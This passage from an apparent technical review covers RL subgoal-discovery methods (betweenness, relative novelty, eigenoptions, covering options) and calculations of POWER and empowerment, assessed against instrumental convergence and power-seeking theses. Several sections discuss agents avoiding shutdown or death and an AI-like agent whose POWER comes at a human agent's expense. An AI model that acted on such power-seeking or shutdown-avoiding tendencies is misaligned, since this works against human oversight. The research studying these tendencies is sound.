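Here cut(A, B) counts moves from A to B, and vol(A) counts all moves that start in A. The sum estimates how likely the agent is to cross between the blocks in one step. If the agent makes 250 moves from each room and crosses the doorway twice in each direction, NCut is 2/250 + 2/250 = 0.016, under the 0.05 that Şimşek and colleagues allowed.

Short trajectories also produce false bottlenecks, even in an empty square room, because the agent may happen to move around two areas and cross between them only once. To filter these out, L-Cut accepts a state only after it has appeared in enough local graphs and bordered a good cut in more than a quarter of them.

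### Entering unfamiliar territory

An agent that walks through a doorway leaves cells it has visited many times and enters cells it has hardly seen. *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning* (Şimşek and Barto, 2004) detects "access states" from this change. These are states that let the agent move to a region that is otherwise hard to reach. The paper defines the novelty of a group of states as 1/√n, where n is the average number of recent visits to them. A state's relative novelty is the novelty of that state and those visited after it, divided by the novelty of those visited before it. If the agent has visited the earlier cells nine times each on average and the later ones once, the relative novelty is 1 ÷ (1/3) = 3.

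In a random walk through two rooms, the doorway scored above 2 on about 7% of visits and other cells on about 0.6%. A single high score is weak evidence, so the algorithm requires more. With the penalties that Şimşek and Barto assigned to mistakes, a state seen 100 times needs at least seven high scores to count as a subgoal, and one seen 1,000 times needs at least 30. The method doesn't use the task's reward, so it can find a subgoal before the agent first reaches the goal.

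### Counting shortest paths

Betweenness comes closest to a direct measure of usefulness across journeys. Şimşek and Barto's 2008 paper defines the score of a state v as

b(v) = Σ (σₛₜ(v)/σₛₜ) · wₛₜ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of a start s and a destination t other than v. σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and wₛₜ is a weight for how much that journey matters. In a corridor of five cells with every weight set to 1, the middle cell lies between eight ordered pairs of other cells, its neighbours lie between six pairs each, and the end cells score 0.

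The subgoals are local maxima, the states that score at least as high as their immediate neighbours. In two rooms joined by a doorway, the subgoals are the cells on either side of the doorway. These cells score slightly higher than the doorway itself because they also lie on some paths within their own rooms.

The weights let a designer include information about the task, and the penalties for moves affect which paths count as shortest. Şimşek and Barto built an open grid in which the penalty for a step from some squares was 100 times that for a step from others. The gaps in the high-penalty ground became local maxima, although no wall separated the two sides. Methods that look only for sparse connections failed to find these gaps. So a bottleneck can depend on the penalties for moving as well as on where an agent can go.

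### Which states the methods selected

Researchers tested these methods mainly on grids of rooms and on the taxi problem, in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger from one of four places and takes her to another. Each state includes the taxi's position, the passenger's location and her destination. The 2008 paper added a playroom, where an agent with an eye, a hand and a movable marker can operate a light, a music button, a ball and a bell, and can frighten a toy monkey by ringing the bell while music plays. It also added tic-tac-toe against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In nearly all these tests, the agents used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, or a version of it that handles options.

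| Environment | Method | Subgoals selected | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | Q-Cut | The passage between the rooms, or both passages where there were two | Faster within 2 to 3 episodes; near-optimal after 20 to 30 |
| Two rooms | Relative novelty | The doorway in 25 of 30 runs; 96% of subgoals within two steps of it | Markedly faster within 10 episodes |
| Two rooms | L-Cut | One subgoal per run: the doorway in 34 of 50 runs, a cell next to it in the other 16 | Much faster than ordinary Q-learning or random subgoals |
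| Two rooms | Betweenness | The cells on either side of the doorway | Large gain over 100 different goals; smaller gains, at best, from random subgoals |
| Six rooms | Relative novelty | 30% doorways, 24% cells next to doorways | Drastically faster |
| Taxi | Relative novelty | 78% reaching or collecting the passenger, 4% gaps in the walls | Dramatically faster |
| Taxi | L-Cut | 93.2% reaching or collecting the passenger, 4.3% gaps in the walls | Faster early on; slightly better than relative novelty later |
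| Taxi | Betweenness | Delivering the passenger, reaching her, carrying her, and two gaps in the walls | Faster than with single actions or random subgoals |
| Playroom | Betweenness | States where the light, the music or the monkey's mood changes | Large gain over 100 different goals |
| Tic-tac-toe | Betweenness | Ten positions from which the agent can set up a fork, plus positions one move from a win | Faster than with single actions; no random comparison |

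The two-room result makes relative novelty look better than it is, because Şimşek and Barto had tuned their decision rule on the same maze. In the six-room maze, which is a fairer test, the algorithm produced about 15 subgoals per run, and nearly half were neither doorways nor next to one. Q-Cut needed a second version for six rooms, which divides the map at each bottleneck it finds and then searches the pieces separately. On average, this version found its first three bottlenecks by the middle of the second episode.

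The betweenness experiments measure less than the others. Şimşek and Barto calculated the scores from the full graph and gave the agent finished options that already followed the best route to each subgoal, so the gains don't account for the work of finding the subgoals and learning to reach them. But for the rooms and the playroom, they set 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals and compared the selected subgoals with equal numbers of random ones. This is much better evidence that the subgoals help with many goals than reaching one fixed goal faster would be.

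### Doorways and acquisitions

Acquisitions, such as picking up a passenger or a key, change what the agent has rather than where it is, so they are closer than doorways to the resources in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. Among the bottlenecks found in the taxi problem, acquisitions heavily outnumber doorways, even though there are fewer of them to find. Şimşek and Barto count 72 access states in the problem, of which 40 are gaps in the walls and 32 concern the passenger.

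This happens because the state includes the passenger's location. She can only get out at her destination, so every state the taxi enters after picking her up is new, whereas after driving through a gap it can return to the squares it just left. A move that the agent can't soon reverse therefore creates a sharper boundary than a gap in a wall, whether or not what it has acquired is useful.

Suppose the middle cell of the five-cell corridor contains a useless coin that the agent can pick up but never drop, and the state records whether the agent has it. There are now ten states, five without the coin and five with it, and the agent can only get from the first five to the second five by picking up the coin. With equal weights, the states just before and just after the pick-up each have a betweenness of 28, while their neighbours have 11, so picking up the coin is the most prominent subgoal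 in the environment even though the coin is useless.

The coin scores highly because half of the possible destinations specify having it. If the designer gives weight only to journeys that leave the agent's possession of the coin unchanged, the score of the state just after the pick-up falls to 8, the same as the middle of an ordinary corridor. A betweenness analysis can therefore show only that an acquisition is useful for a particular set of goals, and those goals should not mention the acquisition itself. A key would pass this test if it opened a door to places the agent had other reasons to visit.

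The same reasoning applies to a battery charger at the closed end of a passage. If the state records only the robot's position, no shortest path between two other positions passes through the charger, so its betweenness is 0. If the state also includes the battery level, every route from a nearly empty battery to a full one goes through the charger, which makes it a bottleneck. The method therefore finds a subgoal that looks like self-preservation only if the designer included the battery level in the state.

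In the playroom, the states form six clusters, one for each combination of light, music and the monkey's mood, and betweenness peaks where neighbouring clusters meet. With equal weights, states with a frightened monkey count as destinations as much as states with a calm one. The selected skills give the agent more control over the room, in the sense that it can change the main settings quickly, but the measure does not depend on which settings are desirable.

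Tic-tac-toe is the only one of these environments with an opponent. The positions that betweenness selected give the agent an advantage over the other player. A fork, for example, threatens to complete two lines at once, so the opponent can't block both. However, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that ended in a win for the agent and 0 to all the others. The positions are therefore useful for one goal, which the designer supplied, and are weak evidence of what agents with different goals would share.

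### Why bottlenecks speed up learning, and when they slow it down

An agent that moves at random rarely finds a doorway. In the earlier example, two 25-cell rooms have a doorway halfway along their shared wall. If the agent chooses equally among the moves open to it, the time it spends in each cell is, in the long run, proportional to the cell's number of links. The doorway's share is 2 in 164, so the agent returns to it once every 82 steps on average. With an option for reaching the doorway, the agent gets there from the farthest corner in at most seven steps, if every move succeeds.

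Options also help the agent learn from the rewards it finds. Klissarov and colleagues explain that when an option leads to a valuable state, the agent can directly update its estimate for the state where the option started, instead of passing the information back one step at a time. They add that dividing a long task at its bottlenecks makes good and bad actions easier to tell apart, because each part has a shorter horizon.

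But there are few formal explanations of why bottlenecks in particular should serve these purposes. In *On the Bottleneck Concept for Options Discovery*, Bacon (2013) wrote that some researchers saw the idea as just a trick because it lacked significant theory. In 2025, Klissarov and colleagues still considered the link between bottlenecks and goals such as maximising reward poorly understood. They named a 2014 study by Alec Solway and colleagues as a notable exception, because it relates hierarchies that follow an environment's bottlenecks to how efficiently an agent learns across a set of tasks.

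The same options can also hinder exploration. Suppose the goal is in the far corner of the starting room, and the agent explores by choosing equally among four single moves and an option that takes it to the doorway. On average, it makes only four single moves before the option takes it back to the doorway. Getting from the doorway to the corner takes at least seven single moves. The chance of choosing seven in a row is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, and most of those sequences lead somewhere else. The option keeps interrupting the search until the agent learns that going to the doorway is worthless for this task.

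Klissarov and colleagues warn that poorly matched options can produce "pathologically bad exploration", and that an agent restricted to a fixed set of options may be unable to follow the best policy. For a similar reason, Şimşek and Barto weighted a false subgoal 100 times as heavily as a missed one. L-Cut worked well in the two-room maze only when the reward included a tiny penalty for each step, which let the agent account for the longer time that options take.

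Random subgoals roughly test whether the choice of subgoal matters. They did not help in the two-room test of L-Cut, where the agent had to learn its options as well as the task. They helped in some of the 2008 environments, perhaps because the agent was given finished options and faced many different goals, but they helped much less than the betweenness subgoals. Part of the benefit of options can therefore come from moving quickly to distant places, which does not require a bottleneck.

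### Larger environments

Most of these methods need a list of states and the links between them, which is impractical for a robot with continuously varying joint angles. L-Cut reduces the problem by using small graphs, so the computation it needs does not grow with the size of the environment. Şimşek and Barto used a similar method for betweenness, collecting local maxima from a new graph after every 1,000 moves. Mannor, Menache and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning via Clustering*, grouped states into clusters and reported significant speedups, especially early in learning. Bacon's algorithm works in continuous spaces because it builds a graph by connecting nearby sampled points. He tested it on a simulated pinball problem. Spectral methods can estimate some of the same properties without building the graph.

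*Bottleneck-Guided Spectral Subgoals For Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) applies the idea to agents that learn from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. The method divides the recorded states into regions and treats states near the boundaries as keypoints. It then works out which keypoints the agent can reach from each of the others. Given a goal, the agent plans a route through the keypoints and uses a separate controller to travel between them. The paper reports good results on navigation and manipulation tasks, and gives a theoretical argument that bottleneck keypoints make useful intermediate goals under suitable assumptions.

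Learning from recordings complicates the search for convergent subgoals, because recordings leave out the possible moves that nobody made, which a graph of the environment would include. If everyone who operated a robot opened the cupboard before touching the kettle, the data may show a boundary there that the kitchen doesn't impose. To check, researchers would need to try the same subgoals on tasks and routes outside the recordings.

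### Whether bottlenecks are convergently instrumental

In their paper on the power-seeking theorems, Turner and colleagues cite Q-Cut as a method that finds convergently instrumental bottleneck states. The description fits if "convergently instrumental" means useful for many tasks. Menache and colleagues did not test this, since each of their mazes had one goal and the algorithm searched for bottlenecks on the way to it. Şimşek and Barto's experiments with 100 random goals support the claim better, at least for environments with distinct regions and for goals spread across them.

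If "convergently instrumental" means that more states remain reachable from these states than from others, the description is mostly wrong for these mazes, because the agent can walk back through any doorway. The mismatch is clearer when moves are irreversible. If the passage were a one-way gate into a large region with no exit, Q-Cut would still find a small number of links between two large areas, and it would choose the first state beyond the gate as its subgoal. An agent that went there could never return to the states on the other side.

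These methods would not normally choose shutdown as a subgoal. A single off state from which nothing follows has a betweenness of 0, because no path passes through it. Separating it from the other states is also a poor cut, because one of the two parts contains only one state. The methods would not produce an option for avoiding shutdown either, because each of their options is for reaching a state. An option for reaching a doorway would steer around a pit on the way, but only because falling in would stop it from getting there.

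The mazes contain no resources, threats or rivals, so Q-Cut's results can't show agents seeking worldly power. In the other environments, the closest thing to a resource is the taxi's passenger, who is useful only for a delivery. None of these experiments tests Goal Pursuit in its ordinary sense either, because the designers built the search for bottlenecks into the agents. The agents could then learn from reward whether to use the resulting options, and their faster learning shows that the options were often useful.

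## Spectral options and the distant states they lead to

Spectral methods use the same graph of states and links that other methods search for doorways, but most of their options lead to states at the far ends of the graph. They find these states with a matrix called the graph Laplacian.

### The graph Laplacian

The Laplacian is a matrix with one row and one column for each state. Each row has the state's number of links on the diagonal, −1 in the column of each neighbour, and 0 everywhere else. In symbols, L = D − A, where A has a 1 for each pair of linked states and D has each state's number of links on its diagonal. For a corridor of five cells, the second cell's row is (−1, 2, −1, 0, 0).

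Suppose we write a number e(s) on each state s. Multiplying the Laplacian by this list gives a new list, in which each state has its number of links times its own number, minus the numbers of its neighbours. An eigenvector is a list for which the result is the original list multiplied by a single number, the eigenvalue λ. One eigenvector of the corridor is

0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59, −0.95,

and its eigenvalue is about 0.38. For the first cell, the multiplication gives 0.95 − 0.59 = 0.36, which is 0.38 × 0.95.

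The eigenvalue measures how sharply the numbers change between neighbouring states:

λ = Σ (e(s) − e(s′))² / Σ e(s)²,

where the top sum runs over all links and the bottom one over all states. A list with the same number everywhere has an eigenvalue of 0 and tells us nothing about the map. The list above has the next smallest eigenvalue, so it varies the most slowly of those that carry information, and it orders the cells from one end of the corridor to the other. The eigenvector after that is 0.81, −0.31, −1, −0.31, 0.81, which separates the middle of the corridor from its ends.

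In two equal rooms joined by a doorway, the slowest-varying eigenvector is positive in one room, negative in the other, and nearly constant inside each. It changes fastest at the doorway and reaches its extremes in the far corners. The same eigenvector can therefore identify the doorway or a pair of corners, depending on whether a method selects the steepest change or the most extreme values.

### Why an eigenoption runs past the doorway

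Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned each eigenvector into a reward for moving uphill on it:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s).

An option trained on this reward, without the task reward, is an eigenoption. Reversing all the signs of an eigenvector gives another eigenvector, so each one yields two options that run in opposite directions.

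An agent that walks the corridor from right to left collects rewards of 0.36, 0.59, 0.59 and 0.36. The total, 1.90, is the difference between the values at the two ends, because the values in between cancel. So if later rewards count in full, the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends, and the best place to end is the state with the highest value. In the two rooms, the doorway has a value of 0, so an agent that comes from the negative room and stops there misses the reward it could have earned by going on to the far corner.

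Machado and colleagues add a "terminate" action with value 0 so that the option can stop. The option ends in any state where no other action has a positive value, and it can start in every other state. At the left end of the corridor, for example, a step back gives a reward of −0.36, and returning would recover slightly less than 0.36 because of discounting, so the option ends there. They prove that with γ below 1 and a finite number of states, every eigenoption terminates in at least one state. That state may be a local peak, since the reward beyond the next dip may be discounted too strongly to outweigh the loss from crossing it.

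### Where eigenoptions end, and what they do for exploration

Machado and colleagues computed eigenoptions for a 10 × 10 open room, an I-shaped maze, and a grid of four rooms, starting with the smallest eigenvalues. The options led to the corners of the open room and along the corridors of the maze. In the four rooms, the first options led to particular rooms, and only the fifth ended at the entrance to a doorway. Later options cover shorter distances, as in the corridor example, where the second informative eigenvector has an extreme in the middle. In the open room, the fourth option ended about twice as often as the second.

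To measure whether these options help an agent explore, Machado and colleagues introduced diffusion time, the average number of steps a random walk needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another. For the five-cell corridor, it is 8 steps. It falls to 3.7 if the agent also has an option for reaching each end, chooses with equal probability among the actions and options that would move it, and stops as soon as it reaches its destination, even partway through an option. With a single option for reaching the middle instead, the diffusion time is 7.9 steps, and the average journey from the middle to a given end rises from 12 steps with no options to 14.4.

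In the larger test environments, the first few eigenoptions increased diffusion time because they interrupted the agent's local search, as a lone doorway option does. Once the agent had enough options, including short ones, diffusion time fell well below that of a plain random walk. In the four-room grid, four options for reaching the nearest doorway, one per room, increased diffusion time. Distance alone does not explain the difference between eigenoptions and doorway options. When Machado and colleagues added options for reaching random states, in 24 different orders, most of these sequences lengthened diffusion time by several orders of magnitude until the agent had options to nearly every state.

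The learning tests gave similar results, with the best performance at 64 options. However, the main test favoured options that end in corners, because the agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. A second set of tests used other starts and goals in the four rooms. Eigenoptions beat single actions in almost all of these tests. They also beat doorway options when the goal was far from a doorway, but doorway options were more competitive when the goal was near one, so neither kind of subgoal was best for every goal.

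### Covering options

Jinnai and colleagues wanted options with a guarantee. Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, start from cover time, the number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state. If an agent has no idea where the reward is, a shorter cover time limits how long it can expect to search. For a map with n states, the expected cover time is at most about

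n² ln n / λ₂,

where λ₂ is the second smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, a version that adjusts for how many links each state has. A higher λ₂ means a better-connected map and a lower limit.

The covering options algorithm takes the slowest-varying eigenvector and finds the states with its highest and lowest values. It creates one option from the first state to the second and another back. It then adds a link between the two states to the map, computes the new eigenvector, and repeats. In a corridor, the first covering options would connect the two ends. Each new pair of covering options takes account of the earlier ones, unlike eigenoptions, which all come from the original map.

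Jinnai and colleagues compared sets of eight options in a four-room grid:

| Options added | λ₂ | Expected cover time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 1,094.8 |
| Eigenoptions | 0.054 | 695.9 |
| Covering options | 0.065 | 672.0 |

Both sets cut the cover time by more than a third, and the gap between them is small. For this comparison, Jinnai and colleagues restricted each eigenoption to start at one extreme and end at the other. Across six problems, including the taxi problem and the Towers of Hanoi, agents with covering options learned as well as or better than agents with eigenoptions. In one large maze, agents that discovered covering options as they went reliably found the goal, while an agent with only single actions did not.

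The proof applies only to an upper bound on cover time, and cover time itself can still rise when a link is added. The proof also requires that no other eigenvector share the eigenvalue λ₂. A square open room fails this condition because the eigenvectors for its two directions have the same eigenvalue, so no single option can raise λ₂.

A more serious limitation for questions about power is that the analysis assumes the agent can get from any state to any other and treats every link as two-way, so it leaves out the irreversible moves that matter most in the theorems about power. Suppose the last cell of the corridor is an "off" state that the agent can enter but never leave. A method that ignores the direction of links gives this cell the same extreme value as any other dead end, so one of its first two eigenoptions would lead the agent into shutdown. Betweenness, however, would give the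 off state a score of 0.

### From maps to pixels

An agent that sees only a game screen has no list of states to put in a matrix. In an early attempt with Atari games, Machado and colleagues described the state by the console's 1,024 bits of memory. They collected 25,000 distinct changes in memory, extracted 1,024 options from them, and chose each option's actions by looking just one step ahead. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, some options went to a particular lane, and one scored 28 points without using the game's reward. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, options led to corners and intersections. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player searches a building full of traps for keys and treasure, options led to staircases, ropes and doors. These examples were picked from 1,024 options per game, so they don't show what a typical option does.

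Later methods avoid the full matrix. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) obtains eigenoptions from the successor representation, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The table's eigenvectors are equivalent to the Laplacian's, and an agent can update the table after every step. Other researchers trained neural networks to output an eigenvector's value for any observation, by rewarding similar outputs for observations close together in time. In *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) point out that earlier networks could learn arbitrary mixtures of the eigenvectors, and give a training objective that recovers the true ones. Mixing eigenvectors can change the subgoal. For example, an equal mixture of the corridor's first two informative eigenvectors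 has its lowest value in the middle cell, so an option that followed it downhill would stop there and never reach the far end.

Deep covering eigenoptions, a 2023 method by Martin Klissarov and Marlos Machado, combines neural networks with repeated option discovery. When the agent explores, it sometimes picks an option at random and follows it until the option ends. Klissarov and colleagues report that the options were effective in three-dimensional navigation and in Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent used options only to explore, and the policy it learned for the task used single actions.

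Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), relies on the task reward to learn when an option is worth using. It learns five informative eigenvectors from the screen and trains ten options on them while it plays. To keep clocks and passing traffic from dominating the eigenvectors, Lintunen and Machado also train a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, which favours features the agent can influence.

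On ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, Wayfarer's median score was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. In a shorter comparison, its median was 2.5 times that of a version without options, but its mean was only 1.2 times as high. In a run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent strongly preferred options soon after it found a new room and returned to single actions as the room became familiar. An agent should treat a purely instrumental subgoal the same way.

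Some of the options look like a search for resources and safety. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, the option for the slowest-varying eigenvector learned to travel through streets and secret passages while avoiding dead ends. By 6% of the way through training, it had reached a gun that the player needs, which takes about 600 correct decisions. In *Pitfall!*, one option crossed a deadly puddle and another jumped over holes. Two options from *Montezuma's Revenge*, learned when the agent had seen only the first room, avoided deadly skulls in rooms it had never entered. One traveled left and used ropes, and the other traveled right and went down ladders.

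No option received a reward for staying alive or for holding a gun. The options probably avoided the skulls because dying interrupts the journey and may send the character back, which loses the reward for distance covered. If so, options with opposite directions all rely on survival as a means, which is a small example of what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But all these options have the same kind of objective, so they are much less varied than the final goals in Bostrom's thesis. Lintunen and Machado call their examples anecdotal, and they don't report how often the full set of options avoided death. The gun is even weaker evidence, because an option that travels far enough may reach it without using it.

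During training, the agent also followed each option for less time than these long journeys suggest. Lintunen and Machado switched off the stopping rule to see where each option would lead. With the rule on, an option had a one in five chance of ending at every step, so it lasted five steps on average. The agent moved toward the distant state but usually chose again long before reaching it.

### Familiar places and costly ones

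The slowest-varying eigenvector of a fixed map has the same extremes however often the agent has visited them. Theophilou and Simsek (2025), in *Novel Exploration via Orthogonality*, modify the Laplacian according to how often the agent has visited each state, so that the extremes fall in the least familiar regions. They prove that eigenvectors with small enough eigenvalues slope towards novel states, on maps with one-way or two-way links. Their method outperformed eigenoptions and covering options across a large collection of environments. Its subgoals depend on the agent's history, so a state stops being a subgoal once the agent knows it well, even if that state is useful for many tasks.

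Penalties can move the subgoals too. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the successor representation with the default representation, which adds up all the routes τ between two states s and s′:

Z(s, s′) = Σ P(τ) · exp(r(τ)/λ).

P(τ) is the probability that a default policy, such as a random walk, follows the route, and r(τ) is the total reward along it. Here λ is a setting that controls how much rewards matter, not an eigenvalue. In the grids, an ordinary step has a reward of −1 and a step onto a red tile has a reward of −20, so one red tile reduces the exponential term as much as twenty ordinary steps do.

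Options built from this representation avoided the red tiles better than options built from the successor representation, but they visited slightly fewer states because the detours took time. When Tse and colleagues added Q-learning, the agents with reward-aware options learned to collect reward faster. The other agents could reach the goal by a short route across the red tiles, so they tended to learn that lower-reward route first.

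Tse and Machado (*DROGO*, 2026) train a neural network to learn the main eigenvector of the default representation directly. Their objective combines the Laplacian's penalty on fast variation with a term that pushes the eigenvector's values at low-reward states towards zero. They tested the method on grids and used the eigenvector to guide learning, but did not build options from it.

The detours come from the penalties that the designer placed on the map, though an onlooker might describe them as self-protection. Tse and colleagues prove that if every state has the same negative reward, the default and successor representations have the same eigenvectors. In their experiments with equal rewards, the two kinds of option behaved very similarly. We therefore can't use such options to learn whether an agent would avoid harm that its reward did not penalize.

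### Whether the endpoints resemble power

Spectral options tend to end in corners and at the ends of corridors, where an agent has few immediate choices. In an open cell, the four moves lead to four different cells, so the potential empowerment over one step is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, which leaves three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. The end of a narrow corridor has two outcomes, or 1 bit. A very far-sighted agent loses little by standing in a corner if it can walk back out, but it gains nothing either. An agent that sought states with many reachable futures would therefore not pick the endpoints that spectral options favour.

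A defender of the comparison could reply that the set of options matters more than the corners they lead to. An agent that can go directly to any corner can reach more with a single decision than one that can only move to the next cell. Options that end in the four corners also cover far more ground than four single moves.

The reply is partly right. Diffusion time and cover time are measured over the whole map and don't depend on one chosen goal, so improvements in both are good evidence that a varied set of travel options helps an agent that doesn't yet know where its goal is. This supports Goal Realization for a repertoire of skills, which is closer to Bostrom's "better technology" than to holding a strong position. It also explains how a set of options can be useful even when its individual endpoints are not, and why the first few options can do harm.

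Options are made of single actions, so they don't let the agent reach any new states, and they don't raise potential empowerment over a fixed number of steps. Having more distinct destinations per decision doesn't guarantee an advantage either. Options to random states also provide more destinations, but most sets of them made exploration far worse. The benefit comes from how the options divide up the map and from their range of lengths. It is largest while the agent is ignorant, because an agent that knows the map and its goal can follow the best route with single actions and has no reason to visit a corner unless the goal is there.

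## Where power and empowerment are highest when calculated exactly

If researchers know all the rules of a small environment, they can calculate how much power an agent would have in each state without training one. They can then compare the states where power is highest with the doorways, corners and keys that option discovery methods select. The two main measures are POWER, which is how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many reward functions, and empowerment, which is how many outcomes the agent can reliably bring about, regardless of reward.

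### Empowerment as a count of reachable states

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a measure that would suit any agent in any environment. They saw a common pattern in people who strive for money, chimpanzees whose high status gives them more choice of mates, and Othello players who try to keep many moves available. Their rule of thumb was that somebody who doesn't know what to do should choose actions that lead to more status, power, money and control. This rule is close to the instrumental convergence thesis and predates Omohundro's paper on AI drives.

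They define the n-step empowerment of a state s as

E(s, n) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ).

A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and Sₙ is what it senses after the last one. The maximum is over all probability distributions over such sequences, so the formula measures potential empowerment.

When every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to a count. Knowing the action sequence then leaves no uncertainty about the final state, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of the final state. This is largest when all the reachable final states are equally likely. The agent can arrange this by picking one sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. If it can be in N different states after n steps, then

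E(s, n) = log₂ N.

On an endless open grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

Turner and colleagues object to fixing the number of steps, and a hub with three spokes shows why. An agent that starts at the hub and must move at every step can be at any of the three spoke ends after an odd number of steps, but only at the hub after an even number. Its empowerment therefore alternates between 1.58 bits and 0, no matter how large the number of steps. With uniform random rewards, POWER instead approaches a single value, 5/8, because a very far-sighted agent alternates between the hub, whose reward averages 1/2, and the best of the three ends, whose reward averages 3/4.

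### Mazes, boxes and predators

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for every cell of a 10 × 10 maze. In one step, the agent can reach two to five cells, depending on the adjacent walls. In five steps, it can reach 11 cells from the worst starting point and 46 from the best. Ten-step empowerment tended to be highest in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covered only ten steps.

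They then put a box on an open grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. If the agent couldn't move the box, empowerment fell slightly near it, from 5.93 to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocked some routes. If the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment rose near it to as much as 7.79 bits. The agent could still reach only 61 cells, but it could produce roughly 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. When Klyubin and colleagues removed the box's position from the agent's senses, the pushable box had no effect on empowerment.

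The box resembles a resource, since an agent near it can change more of the world. But the calculation gives the agent no reason to prefer one location for the box over another, and it would give the same result for a box of gold or a box of sand. Empowerment shares a weakness with betweenness, since both depend on which differences the designer includes in the state. Betweenness, for example, makes picking up a useless coin look important if the state records who has the coin.

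The link with survival is more direct. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a predator by assuming that once it has eaten the agent, all actions have the same effect. The agent then has only one possible future, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. In *Empowerment*, a review of this research, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) say that an agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a natural aversion to death. However, the measure doesn't distinguish death from other forms of helplessness. A robot that can do nothing for the next n steps while it charges also has an n-step empowerment of 0, even though it will be able to do much more afterwards.

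A longer horizon would correct the robot's case, but it can also remove the differences in empowerment between states. Salge and colleagues note that if an agent can reach all 100 cells of a maze from anywhere within its horizon, every cell has the same empowerment, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits. Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the agent senses a complete record of its past actions, because every sequence of actions then leads to a different final state. Such a record makes POWER uniform for a similar reason.

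### How well a local count predicts a central position

An agent can calculate its empowerment from its immediate surroundings, which would be especially useful if the result also contained information about the whole environment. In 2008, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested this in *On Preferred States of Agents* by comparing empowerment with closeness centrality, which requires the whole map to calculate. A state's closeness centrality is 1 divided by the sum of its shortest distances to all the other states, so it is high for states from which the agent can reach the others quickly.

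The first experiment, with the pushable box, started the agent on top of the box and followed every possible sequence of 30 actions, which produced a graph of 419,121 states. Near the box, empowerment and closeness rose together. Where the agent could not reach the box within the horizon, empowerment was constant while closeness still varied. Extending the horizon from three steps to five and then seven widened the area in which the two measures agreed.

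The second test used an artificial network of 400,000 states in which a few states had many links and most had few. Among the most central states, even two-step empowerment was strongly related to closeness, and three-step empowerment was more strongly related. With longer horizons, the agent could reach almost every state from almost anywhere, and the relationship weakened among these central states. Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest horizon and lengthening it until differences appear.

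These tests show that a local count can find well-connected places when the horizon suits the environment, but not how to choose the horizon for an unfamiliar environment. Both test environments also follow the same rules throughout, and Salge and colleagues note that a region just beyond the horizon could work quite differently. They add that nobody had worked out in general when the relationship holds.

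### POWER in larger mazes

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo made similar maps of POWER. In the single-agent part, Harris gave every cell of a maze a random reward between 0 and 1. He computed the optimal policy by value iteration, which calculates the best achievable values from the environment's known rules, and averaged the results over many sets of rewards.

For a short-sighted agent, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. When γ is close to 0, only the next reward matters, and the formula for POWER gives about n/(n + 1) for an agent that can choose among n next cells. If staying put counts as one of the choices, POWER is about 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 where three passages meet. In a deterministic environment, one-step empowerment ranks the cells in the same order, because it also increases with n.

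With a longer horizon, the highest values moved to a few cells near the centre of the maze. Two junctions that had equal values at the shorter horizon now differed, because the agent could reach any cell from one of them in at most seven steps but needed at least ten to reach the far corner from the other. Harris found the same shift on an irregular map of 220 cells.

He describes this as POWER becoming concentrated in fewer states as agents look further ahead, and suggests that far-sighted agents might compete for those states. But each map's colours are scaled to its own lowest and highest values, which exaggerates small differences. Turner and colleagues proved that the POWER of two cells joined by a reversible move can differ by at most 1 − γ. As γ approaches 1, the central cells may therefore stand out more on the map while their advantage in POWER shrinks towards zero.

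### Two agents in one maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents into a maze with 31 cells. Agent H represents a human, and Agent A represents a powerful AI that learns much faster. For each set of rewards, Harris and Suo computed the best policy for H while A moved at random, then fixed H's policy and computed A's best response to it. They then calculated each agent's expected reward from each pair of starting positions, averaged over many sets of rewards.

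The two agents' rewards were independent, so neither had a built-in reason to help or oppose the other. Yet the positions that gave A more POWER tended to give H less. H had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and A stood at a dead end, while A's POWER hardly depended on H's position. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

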